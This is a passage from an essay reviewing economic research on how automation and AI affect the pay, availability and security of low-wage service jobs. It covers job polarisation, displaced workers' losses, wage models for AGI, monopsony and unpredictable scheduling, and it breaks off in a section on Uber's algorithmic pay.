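There is a partial precedent for automation displacing office workers before low-paid service workers. From about 1980, computers and other machines took over much routine clerical and factory work, while jobs grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale, a pattern economists call job polarisation. *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market* (2013), by David Autor and David Dorn, documents the growth at the bottom. Among Americans with no more than a high school education, service jobs such as cleaning, care and food service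 rose from 12.9 percent of working hours in 1980 to 19.8 percent in 2005.

Autor and Dorn compared local labour markets to find out whether computers were responsible. Places that started with more routine work adopted computers faster, and more of their less-educated workers shifted into service jobs. This happened because computers could do bookkeeping cheaply but couldn't clean a room or help someone get dressed.

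But between 1980 and 2005, pay in service jobs rose by about 6 percent a decade after inflation, while employment in them also grew. If crowding had been the main force, pay should have fallen. Demand for these services must have grown faster than the supply of workers, as can happen when people become richer and spend more on work that is hard to automate.

Low-wage workers' pay fell behind in the 1980s, then rose strongly in the late 1990s, when unemployment was low, and rose quickly again after the pandemic. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that the post-pandemic rise reversed about a third of the increase since 1980 in the gap between high and low wages. Employers were short of workers in both the late 1990s and the years after the pandemic, so they had to compete on pay. Displaced workers are much more likely to lower service wages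 when jobs are already scarce.

Workers who move into service jobs can take a large pay cut even when service pay is rising. A factory worker who became a cleaner in 1995, for example, probably earned much less than before, although cleaners' pay in general was about to rise. The claim that displaced workers end up in low-paid jobs is therefore easier to support than the claim that they lower the pay in those jobs.

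The pattern has since changed. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) reports that employment has declined in recent years in both low-paid and middle-paid occupations, while managerial, professional and technical jobs have grown rapidly. The total number of low-paid service jobs stopped growing around 2010, probably because labour became more expensive. The number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000, or 25 percent, between 2013 and 2023, even though the economy added more than 19 million jobs.

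This weakens the idea that there will always be service jobs for people displaced by machines. It is less reassuring for the displaced workers, since a shop assistant cannot easily become a software developer. Some of the jobs that online shopping created are easier to get. Deming and colleagues point to growth in delivery driving and in stocking shelves and filling orders, but those jobs also pay less than the median.

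### What happens to people who lose their jobs

Most researchers who have followed displaced workers for years have found lasting earnings losses. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of displaced workers’ long-term earnings losses*, studied people who lost their jobs in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. These workers earned less mainly because their hourly wages dropped and recovered slowly at best, and less because they worked shorter hours.

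Technology seems to make these losses worse. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online job adverts to measure how quickly each occupation's demand for computer and software skills had grown. People displaced from the occupations that changed fastest lost the most earnings, largely because many of them had to switch occupation. New openings in their old occupation required skills they didn't have, so they took lower-paid work where their existing skills were still useful. Braxton and Taska attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. The workers may have lost their jobs for any reason, so this figure is not the share of job losses caused by machines.

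Bana reached a similar conclusion by comparing shrinking occupations with shrinking industries. A bookkeeper at a failing steel company can keep the books for a hospital. But when companies everywhere need fewer bookkeepers, one who is laid off is much less likely to find work with similar pay.

Researchers disagree about whether displacement pushes people into lower-paid occupations. Forsythe (2018) found that displaced workers move to better-paid and worse-paid occupations at about the same rates as other workers. But they earn 9 percent less an hour than others who make comparable moves, and Forsythe thinks this is because they join lower-paying firms or have less bargaining power. Lachowska and colleagues also found that displaced workers earn less, but they disagree about the cause. They found that losing the extra pay offered by a particular employer explained little of the loss.

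Losses look smaller when researchers include everyone in a declining occupation. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, tracked Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013 and found that occupational decline reduced their total earnings over the period by no more than 2 to 5 percent on average. Many of these workers probably kept their jobs or found good ones in time. The lowest earners in each occupation did worse, losing up to 8 to 11 percent. Sweden spends heavily on retraining and has strong unions, so American workers might not adjust as well.

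The replacement of telephone operators is a close historical parallel to the automation of call centres. In the early twentieth century, connecting calls was a common job for young American women, until telephone companies installed mechanical switches. *Answering the Call of Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, compares cities that made the change at different times. For the young women who entered the workforce after the change, clerical and service jobs, including new kinds of job, made up for the loss, and their employment did not fall. But women who were already operators were more likely a decade later to be in lower-paying occupations or no longer working.

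These studies mostly concern people who earned more than cashiers do. A bookkeeper's pay can legally fall by a third, but a cashier near the minimum wage can't legally be paid much less. If machines take over service jobs directly, cashiers are more likely to lose hours or go without work than to take a large cut in hourly pay.

### Losing the next job instead of this one

Automation can also harm people who keep their jobs, by removing the better jobs they would have moved to. A supermarket cashier might once have hoped to work in the accounts office. If software now does the accounts, her wage is unchanged but her prospects are worse.

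Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, estimated the size of such losses. They used more than 18 million résumés from 2000 to 2017 to measure how often people moved between occupations, and combined this with local wage data to calculate a "career value" for each occupation in each place. This is the lifetime earnings someone in that occupation and place can expect, with later years counting for less. Between 2000 and 2016, rising wages added about $16,100 to the average career value, but worsening chances of moving to a better-paid occupation reduced it by $12,500.

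Robots caused part of this decline. The estimates use the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to separate the effect of robots from local economic trouble. One more robot per thousand workers reduced local career values by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Two-thirds of the reduction came from lower wages in people's current and likely future jobs, and the other third came from poorer chances of moving up. The effect was largest for people with 6 to 20 years of experience, and a college degree gave little protection.

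The method has limits. A worldwide slump in an industry could hit American workers and change robot use in Europe at the same time. People who post résumés online are not typical of all workers, especially in low-wage jobs, and the data end before generative AI. The finding still matters here because it covers all workers in an area, including many who were not displaced by machines. Petrova and colleagues warn that if AI follows the same pattern, office workers could compete for other positions and disrupt career ladders throughout the service economy.

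### Where new jobs are likely to be

In the United States, much of the new work that displaced people could get is in care. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest growing occupations* (2026) projects 847,300 more home health and personal care aides by 2035, an 18 percent increase from 4.7 million in 2025. That is about one in seven of all the jobs the economy is projected to add. The 2025 figure is higher than the 4.3 million jobs used above because the projections include groups such as the self-employed.

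Only three of the 30 occupations on the list have median pay below that of all workers, and nurse practitioners, at the top, earn $132,300 a year. But most of the well-paid occupations require a degree or years of training. Home health and personal care aides account for 43 percent of all the jobs that the 30 occupations are expected to add. These jobs typically require a high school diploma and brief on-the-job training, but no experience, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* profile.

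Their median pay is $35,800 a year, assuming full-time work all year, compared with $50,980 for all workers. PHI (2025), an organisation that campaigns for better jobs in care, estimates that direct care workers actually earn a median of just under $26,000, partly because so many work part-time. Its figure is slightly older and includes other care workers, such as nursing assistants. More than a third of direct care workers live in households with incomes below twice the federal poverty line.

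The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 752,100 office support jobs to disappear by 2035. Even if one person moved into care work for each lost job, they would not fill all the new jobs for aides. On these figures, crowding by displaced workers would not be the cause of low pay in care work.

The conclusion changes if AI advances faster than the Bureau assumes. Office and administrative support has about 18.8 million jobs, so losing a fifth of them would displace roughly 3.8 million people, more than four times the expected growth in jobs for aides. If all of them moved into the nine large low-wage occupations, which have 28 million jobs, the number of workers there would rise by 13 percent. With a labor demand elasticity of 1, pay would have to fall by about 13 percent to employ them all, unless demand grew or some of them found better work.

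Fewer immigrants would reduce competition for low-paid jobs. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* cites other reports linking slower US job growth to a sharp drop in immigration. Immigrants do a large share of home care, so employers may need to hire more displaced American workers, or pay them more.

### Benanav's case for underemployment

The economic historian Aaron Benanav thinks the likely result is underemployment, not mass unemployment. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he agrees with those who fear automation that there is too little demand for labour, but he blames slow economic growth rather than machines. If machines were replacing people at unusual speed, output per worker should have been rising unusually fast, but it had grown slowly for decades. Economic growth slowed, he argues, because as more countries industrialised, the world's factories could make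 more than they could profitably sell, companies invested less, and no other sector grew fast enough to take manufacturing's place.

People who lose their jobs, for whatever reason, still have to pay rent. Economists call the lowest wage at which someone will accept a job their reservation wage. A clerk who is made redundant may at first turn down anything that pays less than her old job. But unemployment benefits in most US states last no more than 26 weeks, and as they and her savings run out, her reservation wage falls until she accepts work she would once have refused. Service employers can often create such jobs if wages are low enough, because lower prices for meals, cleaning and deliveries attract more customers. People who lose good jobs therefore stop being counted as unemployed once they take part-time, temporary or badly paid work.

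Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures support much of Benanav's diagnosis, since weaker productivity growth explains most of the slowdown in US pay growth after 1987. But the diagnosis leaves out so-so technologies, which can displace people without raising productivity much, so slow productivity growth does not prove that automation was harmless. Benanav also wrote before the recent advances in AI. If AI makes productivity grow quickly, his explanation for weak demand will no longer apply, though people who lose their jobs will still be under pressure to take worse ones.

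The official US count of underemployment gives him only limited support. In October 2026, 4.8 million people, less than 3 percent of the labour force, were working part-time for economic reasons. If underemployment is widespread in the United States, most of it must be poor pay, insecurity or work below people's training.

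## Why the remaining human work might be well paid

Automation can raise pay in the jobs that remain, although displaced workers competing for those jobs can also push it down. Economists have described several ways automation could raise pay, including some that would work even if machines could do every job. All of them depend on conditions that may not hold for cashiers, carers and warehouse staff.

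### Baumol's cost disease

Pay can rise even in jobs that machines have not changed. Baumol (1967) explained this in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* by dividing the economy into two kinds of activity. In one, customers want only the product. Someone buying an air conditioner doesn't care how much labour it took to make, so factories can keep reducing that labour. In the other, which includes teaching and live music, customers are paying for the labour itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of human labour, and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce it.

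Suppose a factory worker makes 10 lamps an hour, a carer looks after one client at a time, and both earn $18 an hour. Better machines raise the factory worker's output by 2 percent a year, and factory wages rise just as fast. After 35 years the factory worker makes 20 lamps an hour and earns $36, so each lamp still costs $1.80 in wages. The carer still looks after one client at a time, but care agencies have to pay about $36 too, because carers would leave for the factory if they were still offered $18. The carer's pay doubles, and so does the cost of an hour of care. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease.

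Now suppose that the factory runs without workers. Output might rise a hundredfold, but carers can no longer leave for a factory job, so the agencies don't have to match factory wages. Former factory workers may also apply for care jobs, which would push pay down. Carers still gain from cheaper lamps, and the factory's owners may spend more on care, but nothing makes carers' pay keep up with output. Baumol recognised that the mechanism would fail if something "sealed off" the market for these workers, but he thought this very unlikely.

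If the factory merely shrinks, pay in Baumol's model can keep rising even when almost everyone has ended up in care work, as long as the factory competes for the few people it still needs. But the model assumes full employment. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a 2023 review, points out that it also assumes wages rise for everyone, so that there are always buyers for services. If incomes grow unequally, poorer households can no longer afford some services and the people who provide them lose customers.

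The model fits the past fairly well. US prices for healthcare, education and childcare rose much faster than prices in general between 1990 and 2020, and pay in service jobs rose after 1980 even as computers took over clerical work. But Baumol also thought that shop work allowed no steady gains in productivity, and expected retailing to take up a growing share of society's resources. The number of US retail sales workers has since fallen sharply, so work that is hard to automate now may not stay that way. Higher pay can also destroy jobs. Baumol's extreme example was large stately houses, which became so expensive to run that even wealthy people stopped buying them.

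Laws could preserve some jobs by requiring a person to approve a machine's work. *Why AC is cheap but AC repair is a luxury*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers this possibility, but its author doubts that governments would protect enough jobs and expects the public to resent the cost.

### Comparative advantage

Baumol's argument holds only if there is some work that machines can't speed up. But the economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything. His reason is comparative advantage, the principle that total output is highest when everyone does the work that requires giving up the least other output. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still employs one, because typing would take time away from making deals.

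In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor can provide one worth $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so its owner uses it for that, and the human doctor sees the patient.

The doctor keeps her work, but no patient would pay her more than $200 for an appointment worth $200. She could charge even less if computing became plentiful enough. Suppose the computing needed for an AI appointment falls in value from $2,000 to $900 in its best alternative use. A patient could then buy the AI's $1,000 appointment for $900, a gain of $100, so the doctor could charge no more than $100 for hers. If the price fell to $800, she would have to work for nothing.

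Smith replies that computing never becomes too plentiful in this sense, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, and the cost of diverting it to ordinary work keeps rising. In a society with an average income of $10 million, he suggests, people might happily pay $300 for a haircut. The evidence on computing prices is mixed. The economist Phil Trammell told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the value of a given amount of computation has tended to halve every 18 months. But Patel pointed out that Nvidia's H100 AI chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips were available.

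Smith also claims only that good jobs are possible, and he takes the example of horses seriously. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed urban land and human care, and motor vehicles gave people more profitable uses for both. AI and people both need energy. If making more computing power took only energy, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks this unlikely, because chips are hard to make for other reasons and most governments would step in. He still favours limiting the energy and land that data centres can use, so his case for well-paid human work depends partly on politics.

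### When computing can replace any worker

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to pay in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all useful work with computing power. This includes physical work, since computers can control machines. He assumes that replacing any worker takes a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

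Restrepo distinguishes essential work, which he calls "bottleneck" work, from supplementary work. Essential work has to expand for the economy to keep growing; otherwise, its price rises without limit. It may include food and energy production, logistics, and delivery. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. Restrepo suggests hospitality, customer support, and arts and crafts as examples. Low-wage service work therefore includes both kinds.

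Machines eventually do at least part of all essential work. If only people could deliver goods, deliveries would hold back the rest of the economy, and their price would rise until it was worth using computing for them. From then on, an hour of a delivery worker's time is worth whatever the computing it saves could produce elsewhere:

wage = C × A

where C is the computing needed to replace an hour of the person's work and A is the value that one more unit of computing produces. If C is 50 units and A is 40 cents, the wage is $20. An employer who had to pay more would use machines instead. An employer who offered less would lose the worker to someone who wanted to save computing.

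In the long run in Restrepo's model, C and A settle at fixed values, so wages stop rising, but output keeps growing with the supply of computing. Labour's share of income therefore tends towards zero. Suppose all work, essential or not, is automated to some extent, and replacing the whole workforce would take 100 units of computing. Workers receive half of all income when the economy has 100 units of computing, 10 percent when it has 900, and 1 percent when it has 9,900. Their wages are the same in all three cases.

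Supplementary work can still be done entirely by people, but it pays less than the computing needed to do it would cost, since otherwise machines would take it over. Restrepo explains that this work isn't automated because so many people are available to do it that wages are too low to justify using computing. Waiting tables might therefore remain a human job because a large supply of workers keeps its pay low.

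Pay can rise even when labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that a lower share would raise average wages in all 12 rich countries studied, including the United States, because output would grow by more than enough to compensate. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in labour's share raised wages by an estimated 2.4 percent, and the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The estimates assume competitive markets. If labour's share fell because companies gained the power to raise prices or hold down pay, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too. They also warn that some sectors could lose while the average rises, so the result does not show that low-paid workers would gain.

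### Whether workers would gain from full automation

Restrepo argues that average wages would end up at least as high as before automation. If a small cross-section of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, they would produce and earn what they did before. In a competitive economy, people and machines already work where they produce the most, so the move could not raise total output. The workers must have been adding at least as much outside the zone, and employers competing for them would have paid them for it.

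This result concerns the average, so workers with particular skills can still lose. It also assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI would need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo answers that AGI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he argues, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise, and people own those resources. But a cashier who rents her home would receive little of the income from land, so she could still be worse off.

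Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, think workers are much less certain to gain. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's economy is already partly automated. If the average wage were $10 an hour with no automation, $30 today and $15 with AGI, Restrepo's result would hold, but workers would earn half what they do today. Thompson and colleagues also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute. This objection is hard to answer within Restrepo's model, which doesn't include politics.

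They also doubt that computing will keep growing as fast as Restrepo assumes. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Those figures are old, and the chips that run AI have kept improving for longer. But if computing became harder to expand, people would remain cheaper than machines in many jobs, and full automation could take decades.

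How wages change on the way to full automation depends on what holds automation back. If the obstacle is a shortage of computing power, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually as workers move to other tasks. If the obstacle is that AI cannot yet do the work, a breakthrough can suddenly make a skill much less valuable. Workers whose last remaining task is automated then take an immediate pay cut, while those whose tasks AI still cannot do may earn large temporary premiums.

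### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI, reaches a much darker conclusion by giving scarce resources a larger role. It treats AGI as a huge addition to the supply of workers. Each extra worker adds less to output if the other things production needs do not grow as quickly. In the short run, factories, roads and railways could be scarce, because they take longer to build than computers. In the long run, the limit would be land and energy.

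Barnett uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AGI), K is physical capital and W is land. The exponents a, b and c, which add up to 1, measure how strongly output responds to each input. Wages equal what one more worker adds to output.

With illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a tenfold increase in labour alone would cut wages by 60 percent. If capital grew at the same rate, wages would fall by only about 20 percent. Even if both grew a thousandfold, the fixed supply of land would halve wages, and a doubling of productivity from better technology would offset that. On these numbers, a sudden increase in AI workers threatens wages more than a shortage of land does, unless land becomes much more important to production than in this example.

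Barnett accepts that technology could keep wages stable or rising for many years after AGI arrives, but expects progress to slow eventually, because even 1 percent annual growth for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AGI lowers wages. When all workers are human, wages cannot stay below what people need to survive, because deaths would make labour scarcer. AGI removes that floor if it can do the same work on less energy than a person needs.

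Comparative advantage means that both sides gain from trade, but the best wage available to a person could still be too low to buy enough food.

Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. The formula shows how wages could fall but does not give the timing, which depends on how fast AGI, capital and technology each grow. The forecast also covers only wages, and people could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity even if wages crashed.

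### Which tasks the machine takes

In the nearer future, machines will take over parts of many jobs, and the effect on pay may depend on which parts. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two office jobs that 40 years ago seemed likely to be eliminated by computers. Accounting software took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left them with problems that need more expertise. Inventory clerks were left with counting and stocking shelves after scanners and stock systems took over their harder tasks, such as pricing calculations.

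| Occupation | Tasks that machines took | Change in pay | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Mostly simple | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | Mostly expert | −13% | +175% |

The new accounting job paid more because fewer people could do it, while an influx of people who could do the new inventory job held down its pay. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task needed by how specialised the words in its description were. A large rise in the expertise an occupation required (one standard deviation) was associated with an 18 percent rise in its wages.

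Average pay for accounting clerks can rise because less expert, lower-paid clerks leave, so the increase doesn't mean that the typical clerk of 1980 did well. The figures don't show what happened to those who left. Accounting clerks as a group earned about 5 percent less, because there were 32 percent fewer jobs at 39 percent higher pay. Inventory clerks as a group earned more than twice as much, although each job paid less.

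Stock systems removed much of the thinking from work in Amazon's warehouses and made it easy to hire people. If robots now take over the picking and packing, the remaining jobs could be more technical and better paid, but there would be far fewer of them. In call centres, pay should rise if AI answers the easy questions and leaves the harder ones for people, but fall if it tells novices how to solve hard problems.

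Many low-wage jobs contain little specialised work to begin with. Most people could quickly learn to oversee self-checkouts, for example, so Autor and Thompson's mechanism gives a shop little reason to pay its remaining cashiers more.

### Work that customers want a person to do

Machines can't fully replace a worker if customers value having a person do the work. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, predicts that as machines make most goods cheap, people will spend more of their money on what he calls the relational sector, which includes care, teaching, hospitality and crafts. His precedent is agriculture, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today, because people could eat only so much and spent their growing incomes on other things.

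Household spending gives this some support. The richest fifth of US households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is larger for dining out, entertainment and education. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Learning that a print was unique raised its value by 44 percent if a human had made it, but by only 21 percent if AI had. Imas also cites Starbucks, which tried to run its shops with more automation and fewer staff, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas.

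Art prints are very different from most low-wage work. Customers may want a human carer or waiter, but few mind whether a person or a machine packs their parcel. Some prefer to avoid people, like the passengers who paid extra for driverless taxis. Imas counts nearly 50 million US jobs in relational sectors, but many workers there, such as dishwashers, never meet a customer.

Trammell's more fundamental objection is that performers still receive a negligible share of spending, even though rich people have probably always spent more on them than poor people have, and societies are now hundreds of times richer than in the Middle Ages. He imagines a Mongolian in the distant past predicting that once people had enough horses, yogurt and yurts, they would spend everything else on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy. If AI speeds up the invention of machine-made goods, those could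 absorb most of the new income again. Imas told Patel that the data needed to settle the matter don't exist, because nobody has measured how much more people would pay to keep a human in each kind of work. He claims only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that labour's share of income won't fall.

In *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* (2026), a Financial Times column reprinted in The Irish Times, Sarah O'Connor raises two further problems. One is that customers may prefer human work but fail to recognise it. In one study she describes, people thought less of someone when they learned that AI had written that person's messages, but did not suspect it unless told. This threatens writers and call-centre staff more than waiters, whose customers can see them.

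O'Connor's other concern is who will be able to pay. If a small group receives most of the gains from automation, many people could end up competing to please a few rich customers. Suppose that automation brings $10 million a year to a town of 1,000 households, and that they spend a fifth of it on personal services. That would pay for 40 workers at $50,000 each. If the households share the money equally, each spends $2,000 on services, and 25 households together support one worker. If ten households receive all of it, there could still be 40 jobs at first, but each rich household would employ four people. With plenty of other applicants, these households could offer less than $50,000. Each worker would also depend on a single household and lose her job if it let her go, whereas a worker with 25 customers would lose only 4 percent of her income if one left.

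## What makes remaining jobs insecure

The third premise of the argument covers both insecurity and low pay, but a higher hourly wage fixes only low pay. A nanny who relies on one rich household for all her wages can earn well and still not know whether she will have a job next month, while a cleaner with a permanent contract can struggle to live on a predictable wage.

### What counts as precarious

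Work is precarious when the worker can neither predict nor control its hours, its pay or whether it will continue. The sociologist Arne Kalleberg defined it more broadly in *Precarious Work, Insecure Workers* (2009) as employment that is "uncertain, unpredictable, and risky from the point of view of the worker".

A freelance programmer who earns $100 an hour but doesn't know what she will be working on in six months has uncertain work in Kalleberg's sense. But she sets her own rate, has several clients and can turn projects down. This gives her a good deal of control, so her work isn't precarious by the narrower definition. It would become precarious, even at the same pay, if a single client supplied all her work and could cut her rate or drop her at any time.

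A cleaner who earns $17 an hour for 35 fixed hours a week, in a country that protects her from unfair dismissal, is low-paid but not precarious. A supervisor controls when and how she works, but she can predict her hours, her pay and whether she will still have the job next year. In almost every US state, her employer could dismiss her without giving a reason, so a "permanent" job would be much less secure.

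A ride-hailing driver can choose her own hours, unlike a cleaner who works set shifts, but the company sets the pay for each trip through its app and can close her account. This makes her work insecure even in months when she earns more than the cleaner. If pay per trip falls, she may have to drive longer to cover her rent, which leaves her less freedom to choose her hours.

The British economist Guy Standing argued in *The Precariat* (2011) that insecure workers are becoming a class of their own, with different interests from the old working class. Erik Olin Wright disagreed in *Is the Precariat a Class?* (2016), arguing that secure and insecure workers would mostly gain from the same changes to the economy. Jan Breman objected in *A Bogus Concept?* (2013) that most workers in poorer countries never had secure jobs to lose. Both objections are strong, but neither applies to Kalleberg's definition,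 which describes jobs rather than classes.

### Pay when workers have few alternatives

A machine can lower a worker's pay even if her employer never buys it. Suppose a call-centre agent earns $21 an hour and software that could do her job costs $25 an hour. If the price of the software falls to $19, the employer can credibly refuse to pay her more than $19. In *Robots or Workers?* (2019), Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu built a model of the US economy in which this threat weakens workers' bargaining position and holds down wages while productivity rises. They inferred the effect from economy-wide data and did not observe pay negotiations. The threat also depends on how well and how cheaply a machine could do the job, so today it is stronger in call centres and at checkouts than in jobs that only an expensive robot could do.

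The prospect of automation can make jobs less secure as well as worse paid. An employer who expects to automate a team's work within two years has good reason to hire temporary staff, who are easier to let go.

Employers can also hold pay down when workers have few other places to go. Economists call this monopsony power, and in the standard model the most profitable wage is

w = V × e / (1 + e)

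where V is the value that one more worker adds per hour, and e is the percentage of its workforce that an employer would lose by paying 1 percent less. If an extra carer adds $24 an hour and e is 3, the agency does best by paying $18. If automation eliminates other jobs nearby, carers become less likely to quit. With e at 2, the best wage for the agency falls to $16, although the carers are just as productive as before. A minimum wage of $18 would reverse the cut without making it unprofitable to employ them, since each still adds more than she costs.

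José Azar, Ioana Marinescu and Marshall Steinbaum, in *Labor Market Concentration* (2022), examined online job adverts in more than 8,000 local US markets. A rise in employer concentration from the 25th percentile, where many employers compete, to the 75th, where few do, was associated with a 5 to 17 percent fall in advertised wages, depending on the method. The range is wide partly because places with few employers may differ in other ways that lower pay.

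### A model of how AI creates "bad jobs"

AI could also make jobs worse by changing how much care employers are willing to pay for. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026), a discussion paper from the labour economics network IZA, models how this could happen.

In the model, a worker can do a job carefully or with minimal effort. The employer sees the result but not the effort, and cannot fine the worker for a bad result. Careful work always succeeds. Minimal effort succeeds with probability q, so a careless worker often gets away with it. To make care worthwhile, the employer pays only for good results, and pays at least

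(cH − cL) / (1 − q)

Here cH and cL are the worker's costs of careful and minimal effort, expressed in money. The pay must also be high enough that she prefers the job to her best alternative.

For example, suppose a good day's work by a call-centre agent is worth $300 to her employer, minimal effort succeeds 80 percent of the time, and her best alternative is worth $30 a day to her. The model's central assumption is that AI reduces the cost of minimal effort more than the cost of careful work. With illustrative figures, the employer's choice changes like this:

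| Dollars a day | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the agent of careful work | 60 | 55 |
| Cost to the agent of minimal effort | 40 | 25 |
| Pay needed for careful work | 100 | 150 |
| Pay needed for minimal effort | 70 | 55 |
| Employer's profit from careful work | 200 | 150 |
| Employer's average profit from minimal effort | 170 | 185 |

Before AI, the worker needs $20 to make up for the extra effort of working carefully, but care raises her chance of being paid by only 20 percentage points, so the employer has to offer $100 ($20 divided by 0.2). AI raises that $20 to $30, so the necessary pay rises to $150. The employer now does better by redesigning the job to need less judgement and paying $55 for it. Fahn and colleagues call the job that requires care a good job and the redesigned one a bad job.

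The agent and the employer both lose in this example. After subtracting the cost of her effort, the agent's gain from the job falls from $40 to $30, and the employer's profit falls from $200 to $185. The employer might prefer that nobody used AI, but workers can use chatbots without permission. If pay stayed at $100, the agent would gain more by using AI to coast ($55 on average) than by working carefully ($45).

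Whether the employer keeps the good job depends heavily on the worker's alternatives. If her best alternative were worth $70 a day instead of $30, the employer would keep the good job and raise her pay from $130 to $150. Fahn and colleagues conclude that unemployment benefits and stronger unions could help preserve good jobs. A basic income might have a similar effect by making bad jobs easier to refuse.

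Fahn and colleagues extend the model to a whole labour market, where the problem can reinforce itself. Good jobs become less profitable, so employers advertise fewer of them. Workers then have worse alternatives, which makes offering bad jobs more attractive to other employers. In some cases total employment also falls.

The central assumption fits the call-centre study in which an AI assistant helped novices most and the best agents hardly at all. The assumption would fail if AI made careful work just as easy, or if AI let employers check quality well enough to pay for care directly. Klarna's return to human customer service also suggests that companies sometimes find low quality too expensive.

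The model is less informative about jobs that already require little judgement. Those jobs stay bad after AI arrives, and their pay falls because the work is easier, unless a minimum wage prevents it. The model also leaves out work shifts and dismissals, so a "bad job" in the model could have fixed hours and last for decades. It therefore supports the claim that remaining work will be low-paid, but not that it will be insecure.

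### Unpredictable schedules

Many service employers forecast demand, often with software, and match staffing to it as closely as they can. This reduces wage costs in quiet hours but makes workers' shifts and incomes unpredictable.

The best US evidence comes from the Shift Project, a research group at Harvard and Berkeley that has surveyed more than 300,000 service workers since 2016. It recruits through Facebook and Instagram adverts aimed at employees of large companies, then weights the answers to match the wider workforce. The project's *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (2026) reports that 59 percent of workers in food service, retail, logistics and hospitality usually got less than two weeks' notice of their schedules between 2023 and 2025, and 26 percent worked on-call shifts. Among all US employees, 27 percent get less than two weeks' notice, according to a survey cited in the National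 Women's Law Center's *Collateral Damage* (2025).

*Unpredictable and Unstable* (Bruey, Soto and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 356 fast-food workers in Los Angeles County. In the month before the survey, 70 percent had a shift changed at the last minute and 27 percent had one cancelled. The average worker's busiest week was 13 hours longer than her quietest, a difference of $260 in pay at California's $20 minimum wage for large fast-food chains. Thirty-five percent worked part-time but wanted more hours.

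These workers earned more per hour than the typical American fast-food worker, so a fairly high wage doesn't guarantee a stable income. But the survey combines answers from 2021 to 2025, before and after the $20 minimum wage began in 2024, so it cannot show whether the increase made schedules better or worse.

Unstable hours can also lead to job loss. *Uncertain Time* (Choper, Schneider and Harknett, 2019) followed 1,725 hourly workers in shops and restaurants and linked on-call shifts and short notice of schedules to higher turnover.

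None of this proves that software causes the instability, since managers can also cancel shifts without it. But employers can offer more predictable hours when the law requires it. In April 2023, Los Angeles began requiring large retailers to give 14 days' notice of schedules and to pay extra for late changes. Bruey and colleagues compared retail workers in the city with those elsewhere in California, before and after the law. Relative to the others, the share of Los Angeles workers with less than two weeks' notice fell by 18 percentage points, and the share working on call fell by 22 points. Last-minute changes to the timing of shifts did not become less common.

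The Los Angeles estimate relies on only 188 workers covered by the law. Larger studies have found smaller effects. One, described by the trade publication HR Dive, used data from more than 87,000 workers in four cities and Oregon. It found that similar laws there reduced last-minute changes by six percentage points and that employers did not cut wages or benefits in response. The Shift Project's review, by Schneider, Bruey and Harknett, found no conclusive evidence that such laws reduce hours or employment.

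Enforcement of Fair Workweek laws is weak. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers and managers experiences with Fair Workweek laws* (2025) reports that fewer than a third of covered workers whose managers sent them home early received any of the compensation the law requires. The share was about the same in workplaces without such a law.

### Pay set by software

Uber used to pay its British drivers by the time and distance of each trip and kept a fixed share of the fare, first 20 percent and later 25 percent. In 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing", in which an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid.

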